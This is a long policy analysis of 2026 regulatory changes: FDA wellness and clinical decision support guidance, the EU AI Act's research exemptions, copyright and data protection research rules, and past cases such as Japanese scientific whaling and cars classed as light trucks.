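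The new policy probably mattered more than the dial, because WHOOP's modified feature still estimates blood pressure, which the FDA had said in 2025 was enough to make it a device. Krueger limited the decision to the modified version of this feature only, and she did not say that the feature was no longer a device.

### Software that advises doctors

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), first issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, sets out the four legal criteria for the 2016 exclusion of decision support software. A software function must meet all of them:

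1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

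The third criterion caused the most trouble. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said software was a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a patient's risk score for a particular disease. McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* warned that device law would now cover many products that had been outside it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said the rule made developers add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option.

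The FDA dropped both statements in 2026, but some such software still falls within the definition. A function that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other requirements.

The FDA illustrated this with software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. The software uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that can indicate heart failure. Two small changes bring it back under FDA oversight:

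| Software for doctors | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatment options | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Cardiovascular risk from the four inputs above | Device | Rules not enforced |
| Same prediction, also using genetic variants of no established relevance | Device | Device under FDA oversight |
| Same software, predicting an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device under FDA oversight |

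The 24-hour version differs because a doctor may have to act before checking how the software reached its answer. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says this bias increases when people have to act urgently.

Gonzalez and Newberger pointed out that the FDA had not said how far in the future a predicted event must be for software to avoid review. The agency gives some guidance in another example, where software can estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant without FDA enforcement, but software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements remains under oversight. Developers still don't know how the FDA would treat a prediction about the next week.

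The FDA also loosened its interpretation of two other criteria. In 2022 it defined medical information about a patient as the kind that doctors normally discuss with each other or with patients. Under the new guidance, less commonly discussed information can also qualify if accepted sources support its relevance to care. For the fourth criterion, the FDA now accepts a summary of how the software works, with detail suited to the user.

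That could help companies that sell general-purpose models to doctors, since it would be difficult to explain fully how such a model reaches an answer. But the FDA still recommends describing the data behind the software and the clinical studies that tested it. A developer may struggle to do this for a language model trained on a large part of the internet and used for thousands of questions.

The new guidance changes much less for chatbots aimed at the public, such as ChatGPT Health, because the exclusion still does not cover tools for patients. If the same model gave the same list of possible diagnoses to a doctor and to a patient, only the version for doctors could qualify for the exclusion.

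### Products the FDA chooses not to regulate

When the FDA uses enforcement discretion, it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply to a product. The product is still legally a device, but its maker can sell it without the usual review. These requirements don't apply to products that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device.

Under the wellness policy, the FDA often does not decide which of these situations applies, because it says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to find out whether they are devices. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* notes that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective. A customer who hears that the FDA "allows" a feature could easily assume otherwise.

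Enforcement discretion also gives companies less certainty than an exclusion would. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency can withdraw its discretion without asking Congress to change the law. Gonzalez and Newberger thought this flexibility may be one reason the FDA used discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, but they found it unclear why the agency had not simply said that such software meets the third criterion.

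Some wellness products may also go unsupervised. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees many household products, generally has no authority over medical devices under its main law. The FDA could therefore choose not to regulate a wellness product that is legally a device, and the Commission could not treat it as a consumer product. The FDA says it may consult the Commission about borderline products, which would help if someone noticed a problem.

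### Possible reasons for the change

Companies had been objecting to the decision support rules for years. RAPS's *FDA Relaxes Oversight of General Wellness Devices* mentions an industry group's petition, reported in February 2023, asking the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. In April 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy, who later became chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the guidance departed unacceptably from the 2016 law, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA kept the guidance until 2026, so complaints alone probably don't explain the timing of the change.

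The Trump administration's policy explains it better. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the two documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA issued them without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger considered unusual for changes of this size. FDA Law Blog noted that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had also expressed support for wearables a few weeks before the WHOOP letter.

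But the FDA sent that letter under the same administration. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency's device centre had been out of step with the administration and that the new guidance brought the two closer. This plausibly explains why the agency reversed itself within six months, although it is an outsiders' interpretation.

Legal doubts may also have contributed. Gonzalez and Newberger described the FDA as "on thin ice" in the WHOOP case, and the agency did abandon the idea that measuring blood pressure is enough to make a product a device. Legal doubts explain the changes to decision support less well. If the FDA had accepted that its interpretation of the third criterion was wrong, it could have corrected it. Instead, it kept much of that interpretation and promised not to enforce it in some cases.

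Small companies may also have had reason to complain of unfair treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors. In their experience, smaller, more cautious companies that asked the FDA about similar products were told that those products were medical devices. The new policy may correct this, but their account does not show that fairness was the FDA's motive.

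On balance, the administration's policy probably determined when the FDA acted, while older complaints influenced which rules it changed. It is difficult to be more precise, partly because the FDA did not publish drafts for comment, so there are no formal responses to compare with the final wording. WHOOP's meetings with officials show that it had access to the agency, but they came before the warning letter and did not prevent it. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the FDA's explanation that the decision support guidance had to "adapt to the times", which is compatible with any of these motives.

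### Disagreement about how much changed

Most of the lawyers who commented considered the wellness change large. McGuireWoods' *FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness Exception* said it "materially expands" the features that may avoid device regulation, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) called it a departure from the FDA's position on blood pressure. The FDA presented the new policy as a clarification, which is hard to accept for blood pressure because the agency had told WHOOP the opposite six months earlier.

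Opinions differed more on decision support. Medmarc's headline called the new guidance an overhaul. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates "incremental", and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) said the FDA had softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. Both views are reasonable, because the four criteria are unchanged but a company with a cardiovascular risk calculator may now be able to sell it without FDA review.

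Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcomed the changes but wondered whether the FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can mislead doctors if nobody has validated the software properly. But requiring software to list weaker alternatives beside the best treatment would not necessarily have made patients safer.

Neither document settles how the FDA will treat generative AI, which produces text or images. Makary promoted both as support for AI, but the wellness policy does not discuss it, and the decision support guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" only as one way software might produce a recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* said that companies had lacked clarity about both wellness chatbots and wearables, and that the 2026 update only partially addressed the problem.

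A chatbot company can still use the wellness category. The FDA accepts a claim that a product helps people "manage stress", but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. A general-purpose model could have the same conversation with a worried user under either description. The company would have to keep disease claims out of its advertising and keep the product from giving treatment advice, which is harder to guarantee for a chatbot than for a wristband.

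### The European changes

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI would then stop applying directly to these devices, though the Commission could later add similar requirements to medical device law. The proposal can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

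A separate law amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying device makers' high-risk duties by a year, to August 2028. Device law still applies, so an AI system for diagnosing cancer needs its usual assessment before sale.

These changes, along with those in the United States, are of different kinds:

| Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| FDA accepts blood pressure estimates as wellness features | Redefinition of the wellness category, with the legal definition of a device unchanged |
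| FDA closes the WHOOP case | Relaxed enforcement for one modified feature |
| FDA allows single recommendations and some risk scores for doctors | Relaxed enforcement |
| FDA broadens "medical information about a patient" | Redefinition by interpretation |
| EU moves the start of high-risk duties to August 2028 | Delay set by law |
| Commission proposes to move medical devices within the AI Act | Proposed redefinition of which products the high-risk duties cover directly |

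The wellness change is partly redefinition and partly relaxed enforcement, because the FDA redefined the category and then used it to decide which products to leave alone. For a company that wants to sell a product now, the two can have much the same result. The difference matters more if policy changes. A future FDA commissioner could end the relaxed enforcement by issuing new guidance, perhaps as quickly as Makary's FDA introduced it, while the EU would need another law to bring its high-risk duties forward again.

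## Scientific research exemptions in AI, copyright and data law

The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research can benefit a company more than the FDA's wellness policy. A system that qualifies for the exemption falls outside the Act altogether, whereas a wellness product may still be a medical device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and an authority that disagrees has to challenge that decision afterwards.

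EU copyright and data protection law also give research special treatment. Judges and officials in both fields have already had to deal with research that companies pay for or profit from, a problem the AI Act's drafters left largely unresolved.

### Two exemptions in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

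A company can rely on the development-phase exemption while building a product it intends to sell. The exemption ends when the company places the system on the market, which means offering it to others in the EU for the first time, even free of charge. It also ends when someone puts the system into service, which means using it for its intended purpose for the first time. For example, a hospital puts an AI system into service when it starts diagnosing patients with it.

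The scientific-use exemption covers finished systems and has no end date, but research must be their only purpose. A university qualifies if it builds a program to analyse cancer images and uses it only in laboratory studies. It would lose the exemption if doctors began using the program to diagnose patients.

The development-phase exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a six-month trial of a diagnostic system in a hospital. Developers can still run such trials under the Act's rules, with the participants' consent and official approval. But the Act does not define "real-world conditions" separately, and Meszaros and his co-authors use a hypothetical system to show the trouble this could cause. The system records consultations in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory, where developers test its predictions without any doctor seeing the results. If the system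 is meant for diagnosis, this may still count as real-world testing, because the developers are testing it for that purpose. A check that the data transfer works might not count.

Recital 25 of the AI Act, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, explains the purpose of these exemptions. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how courts read the articles. According to this one, a product from exempt research must comply with the Act once it reaches the market. Any other AI system that "may be used" for research also remains subject to the Act. This matters for general-purpose models because scientists could use almost any of them for research.

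### Four combinations of purpose

The scientific-use exemption has two conditions, one about why the developers made the system and one about why someone put it into service. Meszaros and colleagues worked through the four possible combinations:

| Developed solely for research? | Put into service solely for research? | Exempt? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A university's image program, used only in laboratory studies |
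| Yes | No | No | The same program, once a hospital uses it in routine care |
| No | Yes | Unclear | A skin cancer detector whose developers give up their clinical plans and use it only for research |
| No | No | No | A commercial diagnostic tool that a hospital uses on patients |

Read literally, the exemption does not cover the skin cancer detector, because its developers once meant it for patients. This would be odd, because two research groups could use identical detectors in identical ways, and only the group that had once hoped to treat people would have to comply with the Act. The exemption could instead be read as depending on the developers' purpose at the end of the work, but then a company could qualify just by saying its purpose had changed. An authority would find it hard to prove what the company had originally intended.

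Meszaros and his co-authors are more certain about a tool that a laboratory buys. In their example, a company develops a system for diagnosing lung cancer and a university buys it purely for research. Here too, a system developed for another purpose is put into service only for research, but they conclude that it is not exempt. The company had completed it as a medical product, and Recital 25 keeps such products under the Act even when researchers use them.

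### A general model sold to laboratories

A general-purpose model sold to laboratories most resembles the lung cancer system. GPT-Rosalind-6 shares its weights with OpenAI's general model, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it developed the model solely for research, even if every customer signed and followed a contract limiting the model to laboratory work.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a slightly harder case, because OpenAI trained it further on life-science data. A company in this position could argue that it specifically developed the new version for research, whatever the original model was for. An authority could reply that the original training was part of the development and supplied most of the model's abilities. The authority's argument would probably be stronger, given the word "sole".

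A company would have a much stronger claim to the exemption if it trained a new model for laboratories and never offered it to anyone else. Article 2(6) does not limit how capable an exempt model can be. The model could write software, plan long projects and direct other agents, as long as its makers and users kept to research. The exemption would cover a broadly capable agent on the same terms as a narrow tool like AlphaFold.

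It is unclear whether the company could sell such a model and keep the exemption. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. They conclude that it covers only in-house research and direct use by a research partner. Meszaros and colleagues treat putting into service and placing on the market alike. On the narrower reading, a company that offered its model to laboratories in general would lose the exemption. It might answer that it supplies each laboratory directly, which is one way of putting a system into service.

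The exemption may also matter less to drug researchers than it seems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the drug industry group EFPIA believes that the high-risk rules would not govern "most uses of AI in medicines R&D" even without the exemption. EFPIA represents companies that would benefit from this interpretation, but the argument is plausible because a program that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein is not normally a medical device. Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules* reported that EFPIA also expected the research exemption to cover AI for discovering and developing drugs.

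The duties on general-purpose model providers are probably the larger concern for the seller of a general model. They apply regardless of what customers use the model for. A model exempt under Article 2(6) would not be subject to those duties either.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may also keep a model to itself and use it for research, including research on better AI. The Act can still apply even if nobody outside the company ever uses the system. Wernick and Meding explain that putting an AI system into service includes the maker's own use of it in the EU.

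The company could still claim a research exemption by arguing either that the model is unfinished and everything it does is development, or that the model's only purpose is scientific research and development. An automated AI researcher fits the second description fairly well, because it is meant to do research and development. Being a business may not disqualify the company. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would, in certain circumstances, treat the work of units such as Google Health as scientific research rather than product development.

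The word "sole" limits this argument. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, but Anthropic also sells the model to the public. A company with an unreleased model would have a better case if its staff did not use the model for customer support or to write code for existing products. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model might qualify, although outsiders do not know what else the company uses it for.

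Recital 97 states that the duties on model providers should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The most capable internal models would probably pass the compute threshold for systemic risk, so it is unclear whether the research exemption would cover them.

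Location may matter more than any of this, because the rule on in-house use covers use in the EU and most leading developers work in the United States. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a foreign system's output. If a company used an internal model in California to find a better training method, then built that method into a product for European customers, it is unclear whether the method would count as output. The finished product would have to comply in any case, but by then the company would already have used the internal model.

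### Colonna's argument about regulatory arbitrage

Before the AI Act became law, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that its research exemption created opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, meaning the use of gaps or ambiguities in the law to avoid stricter rules. Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), the announcement of a seminar she gave, summarises her argument. She said the problem arose because the proposed Act ignored how modern research projects cross disciplines and involve many public and private organisations, both of which could use the exemption as a shield.

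Suppose a university, a hospital and a software company develop a diagnostic system together. The university wants to publish papers, the hospital wants a useful tool and the company wants a product. Each could reasonably describe the joint work as research, while the company learns how to build and sell the system. Colonna also argued that the exemption did not clearly exclude commercial research and development, and that it would be "inequitable" for organisations to claim it if they kept their results secret.

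Lawmakers adopted the final text in 2024, but much of her criticism still applies. In 2026, Meszaros and colleagues made a similar argument about the final Act, warning that companies might develop a model "under the guise of scientific research" and commercialise it later. EU law has no common definition of scientific research that an authority could use to reject a company's claim to be doing it.

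Such a company would often gain only a delay, because it would have to comply when it released the product. The delay might even make complying more expensive. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk systems assume a provider assesses risks and keeps technical documents throughout development. Compiling those documents afterwards is harder. The exemption is more valuable to a company that never plans to release the model, or that wants only the data and methods the research produces.

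### Obeying the letter of the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) tries to list the ways companies might do this. It uses the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that complies with the wording of a law but defeats its aim. The paper looks for tactics that would also save a company money, and cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or add as much as 17% to development costs. Openly breaking the law is riskier, since Wernick and Meding put the maximum fine for violating certain high-risk rules at €15 million.

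Yew and her co-authors sort the tactics by what they target: the scope of the Act, its exemptions, or the categories that determine how strict the duties are. Tactics that use the research exemption fall in the second group. A company could structure commercial work as research and keep the findings to itself, or publish them without the code needed to reproduce them. It could also use attractive research jobs to keep talented people away from competitors, build up patents, and give up the exemption once it was strong enough to afford compliance.

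How to judge these examples depends partly on what the exemption is thought to be for. Yew and colleagues think it should spread knowledge and help smaller companies compete, but they acknowledge that the Act does not explicitly require exempt researchers to publish anything. A laboratory that keeps its research secret may therefore be using the exemption as written.

Their account of leaks from research into products is more convincing. The same team at an AI company sometimes does both research and product work, and large organisations often lose track of where their data came from. A manager could move a project into the research department, knowing that some of its data or models will probably end up in a product later. Yew and colleagues call this "willful blindness". Because the company foresees the leak and finds it convenient, it is hard to distinguish from relabelling.

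Companies might also do the reverse and present a specialised system as a general one. Many AI systems for education are high-risk under the Act. A company could, without changing its teaching product, describe it as a general-purpose model with education as one of many uses, and so come under the lighter duties for model providers.

Yew and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening, because some AI companies describe their technology as general and also sell it to schools. That is weak evidence of avoidance, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to sell a general model to schools. The tactic also may not remove the stricter duties. Data Protection Report notes that they can pass to a customer that uses the tool for a high-risk purpose. A school or university might then have to document and assess a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

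Nearly all of these tactics are hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found "little documentation" of such conduct under the AI Act, and supported their predictions mainly with older cases from other fields, such as scientific whaling and cars sold as light trucks. Meszaros and colleagues also call their examples purely hypothetical. In one, a Belgian company has its model tested on patients in India. In another, a developer splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, gets approval to test the part that prepares images, and keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they benefit indirectly from the hospital data. Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably break the law if they affected people in the EU.

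The European Commission has since tried to block some of these routes. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat several connected systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so splitting a product does not avoid high-risk status. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not change that status either. Yew and colleagues had suggested that a company might add a reviewer to make a separate argument, that its product was not an AI system at all.

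We cannot yet conclude much from the lack of observed cases. Most high-risk duties have not taken effect, so companies have had little reason to avoid them and authorities could not enforce them. Companies also rarely announce why they classified a project as research.

### Guidance and the complaint that the exemptions are too narrow

Companies and researchers have asked for clearer rules. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) includes a request to "clarify the research exemption". When it proposed amending the AI Act later that year, the European Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance about Articles 2(6) and 2(8), including how they apply to medicines and medical devices before clinical use. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that stakeholders still wanted more detail on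 the same points. The draft guidelines of May 2026 address whether a system covered by the Act is high-risk, which is a separate question.

Wernick and Meding also want clarity, but for the opposite reason from Colonna. They think the exemptions are too narrow, so the rules may apply to scientists who don't intend to sell anything. AI researchers normally publish their code and models on sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, and leading conferences encourage this. But a free download can count as making a model available on the market. A university group without the lawyers or budget of Google or Meta might then have the same duties as those companies.

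A university can reply that the Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and that a research group posting its model alongside a paper is not engaged in one. The exemption for open-source software may also help, though not for high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding argue more generally that scientists should not have to work through so many exceptions before they publish. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, add that paperwork is hardest on small research centres. They fear a repeat of data protection law, where they believe the special rules for research produced more bureaucracy than freedom.

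The same exemption can be too generous to large companies and too narrow for small laboratories. A large company can pay lawyers to find and defend a favourable interpretation, while a university may abandon a project because it can't risk being wrong. Clearer wording would help universities most. Wernick and Meding accept that an overly generous interpretation would weaken the Act's duties on companies.

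### LAION and data laundering

One copyright dispute about research and commerce involves LAION, a German non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for training AI. Its best-known dataset contains more than five billion links to online images, each with a text description. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while compiling the dataset.

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Both require lawful access to the material. Under Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive, research organisations may copy material to mine it for scientific research. Under Article 4, anyone may do so for any purpose unless the copyright owner has opted out by reserving the right. Owners cannot opt out of Article 3, so an AI developer that could rely on the research exception could copy works even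 if their owners had opted out under Article 4.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. The court treated LAION as a research organisation under the German version of Article 3, and accepted that compiling a dataset can be part of research if people can later use the data to gain knowledge. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies also used the data. A higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025.

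Critics call it "data laundering" when a research body collects and publishes material under rules that favour research, and a company then uses that material for a commercial product. Stability AI, for example, helped to fund LAION, and the developers of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, trained it on LAION's data. Yew and colleagues cite a 2022 essay by the technology writer Andy Baio, who argued that academic and non-profit researchers were shielding technology companies from accountability.

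The charge of "laundering" is partly fair, because Stability AI benefited from a collection that it might have had more legal trouble assembling itself. But the word suggests that the data is now free of legal problems, and the court decided only whether LAION could copy a photograph to build its dataset, not whether a company could train a commercial model on that dataset. Since the dataset contains links to the pictures, a company has to download them again and needs its own legal basis for doing so.

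EU law also denies the Article 3 exception to a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke had not shown that Stability AI was in this position, and LAION's data was available to universities and the company's competitors on the same terms. The rule would not stop a company from benefiting from an open dataset it helped to pay for.

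Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training*, an account of an academic study, criticises the court for paying too little attention to the limits of the research exception and for confusing data mining with AI training. It also warns that commercial developers may now explore partnerships with organisations that qualify for Article 3. If they do, these organisations could offer companies, as a service, the research label that protected a non-profit organisation.

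### A definition that allows commercial interests

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The definition would cover technological development and expressly allow research that also aims to further a commercial interest. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package, and the Atlantic Council noted that the European Parliament and the member states still had to enact it. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* still said the GDPR had no formal definition, so the proposal had apparently not taken effect.

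A company with research status can more easily reuse personal data collected for another purpose to train AI, and can keep that data longer. It can sometimes refuse a request to delete data, if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously harm it. These exemptions could determine whether a company goes ahead with training a medical model on old hospital records.

The proposal looks like a large concession to business, but data protection authorities already accept much of it. The GDPR's own recitals include privately funded research. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recognises in its Guidelines 1/2026 that scientific research may have commercial aims. The board instead asks whether the research is genuinely scientific, and suggests six factors:

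- a systematic method, with a research plan and a hypothesis or stated objective
- the ethical standards of the field
- results that others can check, normally through peer review, with allowance for trade secrets
- qualified researchers who can make scientific choices without undue pressure
- an aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- a possible contribution to scientific knowledge, or a new way of applying it

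A project that meets all six factors is presumably scientific research. If it fails one, the organisation can still explain why the project qualifies. A company training a medical model might easily meet the factors on method and novelty, but could struggle to show that its researchers were free to follow the evidence if managers had already fixed a launch date. The factors would help an authority reject projects that are research in name only, because most of them concern things the authority can check in documents and interviews.

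None of these exemptions concerns what the resulting model can do. A team could do genuine research, follow an excellent plan, publish its results and still end up with a general-purpose model that someone could later use for something else.

The three laws attach research status to different things:

| Law | What has to qualify | Position on commerce | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | The system or model | Not expressly excluded | The Act does not apply |
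| Copyright directive, Article 3 | The organisation and its purpose | Excludes bodies under a company's decisive influence that give it preferential access | Copying for data mining without an opt-out |
| GDPR | The use of personal data | Allowed if the research is genuine | More freedom to reuse and keep data |

One project can therefore qualify for a research exemption under one law but not another. A drug company could process patient data as scientific research under the GDPR while using a general-purpose model that remains fully subject to the AI Act. The same company would not normally count as a research organisation under copyright law. If the Commission's definition becomes law, however, a developer seeking the AI Act exemption could cite it as evidence that EU lawmakers consider commercial research to be scientific, but would still have to meet the Act's separate "sole purpose"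 requirement.

### Commercial science

There is a strong case for letting commercial research qualify. Drug companies do much of the work of turning biology into treatments, and they would not do it without a commercial interest. Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, developed AlphaFold. An exemption limited to non-commercial research would exclude some of the most useful science done with AI.

Universities can't easily separate themselves from business. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require researchers to have a private partner, even for work with no obvious application. Scientists often cannot tell whether a discovery will have commercial value. If authorities treated every such partnership as commercial, researchers might drop projects or move them abroad. Non-profit groups that give away models for predicting disease or responding to disasters might also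 withdraw, leaving the field to companies that can afford to comply.

In *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, copyright scholars Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues propose a broad research exception that applies in every EU country and a more flexible approach to partnerships between public bodies and companies. They argue that existing restrictions hinder research across borders. Their proposal would help honest partnerships, but it would also make it easier for a company to partner with a university more for its legal status than for its expertise.

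An exemption can cover commercial research without covering every commercial use of a system. A drug company that asks an agent to compare two molecules is doing research even though it hopes to sell the result, but using the same agent to draft a supplier contract is not research. Under the AI Act's "sole purpose" test, the first use can qualify, while a system that also does the second can still be denied the exemption. The test is much harder to apply to an AI company, whose research often consists of improving the product it sells.

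Meszaros and colleagues recommend focusing on whether an activity is exclusively scientific research and giving less weight to whether the organisation is public or private. They also want a procedure for deciding when a system has moved from research into real-world use, and more transparency about projects with private partners. Such a procedure would suit a diagnostic program, which moves into real-world use when doctors start using it to help treat patients. A general agent in a drug company's laboratory could move into real-world use whenever someone in the sales department logged in, without any change to the model.

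## Earlier products that claimed an exempt purpose

The AI Act's research exemption is so new that there is little evidence of how companies use it, but other laws have treated some purposes more leniently for decades. Japan hunted whales under research permits, carmakers built passenger vehicles that counted as trucks, and medical laboratories tested patients with products sold only for research. Duke University claimed a research defence in a patent case and lost.

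### Scientific whaling

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the treaty's other rules, and the government decides how many whales can be killed. The International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, has a Scientific Committee that can comment on a permit but cannot block it.

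In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season. The programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales in 2005 and added two other species. Japan started it before the commission's Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the first programme. The whaling treaty allows the sale of meat from research whaling.

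Australia sued Japan in 2010. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a summary of the judgment, explains the two-part test that the judges used. They asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. They did not define scientific research, judge the importance of Japan's aims or inquire into the private motives of its officials. Instead, they compared what Japan had planned with what it did:

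| Species | Annual target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan kept the same targets throughout but said it could get meaningful results from much smaller catches. The judges took this as a sign that the minke target was larger than the research needed. The samples of fin and humpback whales were too small by Japan's own calculations. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with non-lethal methods.

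The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* called the majority's reasoning "seriously flawed" because the majority described the hunt as scientific research and then denied that the permits were for that purpose. The two findings are compatible, though, because scientists can learn something from a hunt much larger than their research requires. Yusuf also argued that reviewing a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job. That is a stronger objection, since sample sizes are a technical matter, but the committee had no power to stop the hunt.

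The judgment led to a smaller hunt, but Japan continued to label its whaling as research. It killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season, then began a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, which it met in each of four seasons. In 2015 it also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, which made a second lawsuit of this kind much harder. Japan used the research label until 2019, when it left the treaty and no longer needed the exemption. It then resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters, with a quota of 227 whales for the rest of that year.

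### Passenger vehicles that counted as trucks

US fuel economy law gives carmakers a reason to call a vehicle a truck, because a company's light trucks have to meet a lower average standard than its passenger cars. Under rules adopted in 2024, the estimated requirements for model year 2031 were 65.8 miles per gallon for passenger cars and 45.4 for light trucks.

A vehicle could qualify as a light truck however its buyers used it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007), an older vehicle could qualify if its seats came out to leave a flat floor for cargo. Chrysler's PT Cruiser was small and shared a platform with the Dodge Neon, a car. CBS News reported that a flattened rear floor and removable seats were enough for regulators to accept it as a truck. Its relatively good fuel economy then raised Chrysler's truck average, according to WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*.

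The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these rules, applied the definition fairly literally. In one letter to a company, it wrote that a vehicle appeared to qualify because its second and third rows of seats could easily be removed to leave a flat surface. It added that the vehicle might fall into a different class under its safety standards.

In 2006 NHTSA made it harder to qualify as a truck this way by also requiring three rows of seats. The change excluded the PT Cruiser but gave carmakers a reason to add a third row. Vehicles could also qualify by having four-wheel drive. According to the Department of Energy, smaller two-wheel-drive SUVs were reclassified as cars, while four-wheel-drive versions of the same models could remain trucks.

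The agency rewrote the definition again in September 2026. From model year 2030, three rows of seats will no longer be enough to meet it, and a vehicle will have to meet all four measures of ground clearance to qualify as an off-road model. The National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports that NHTSA expects the change to turn some crossovers, minivans and sport utility vehicles into passenger cars. The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* quotes the Transportation Department as saying the change will remove the incentive to "alter designs for classification purposes".

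The same rule that will move these vehicles into the stricter passenger car category also loosens that category's standard, lowering the estimated requirement for 2031 from 65.8 to 40.2 miles per gallon. Congress has also reduced the penalty for missing the standards to zero, so automakers currently gain less from the truck label than they did before. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that California and other governments have sued over the rule.

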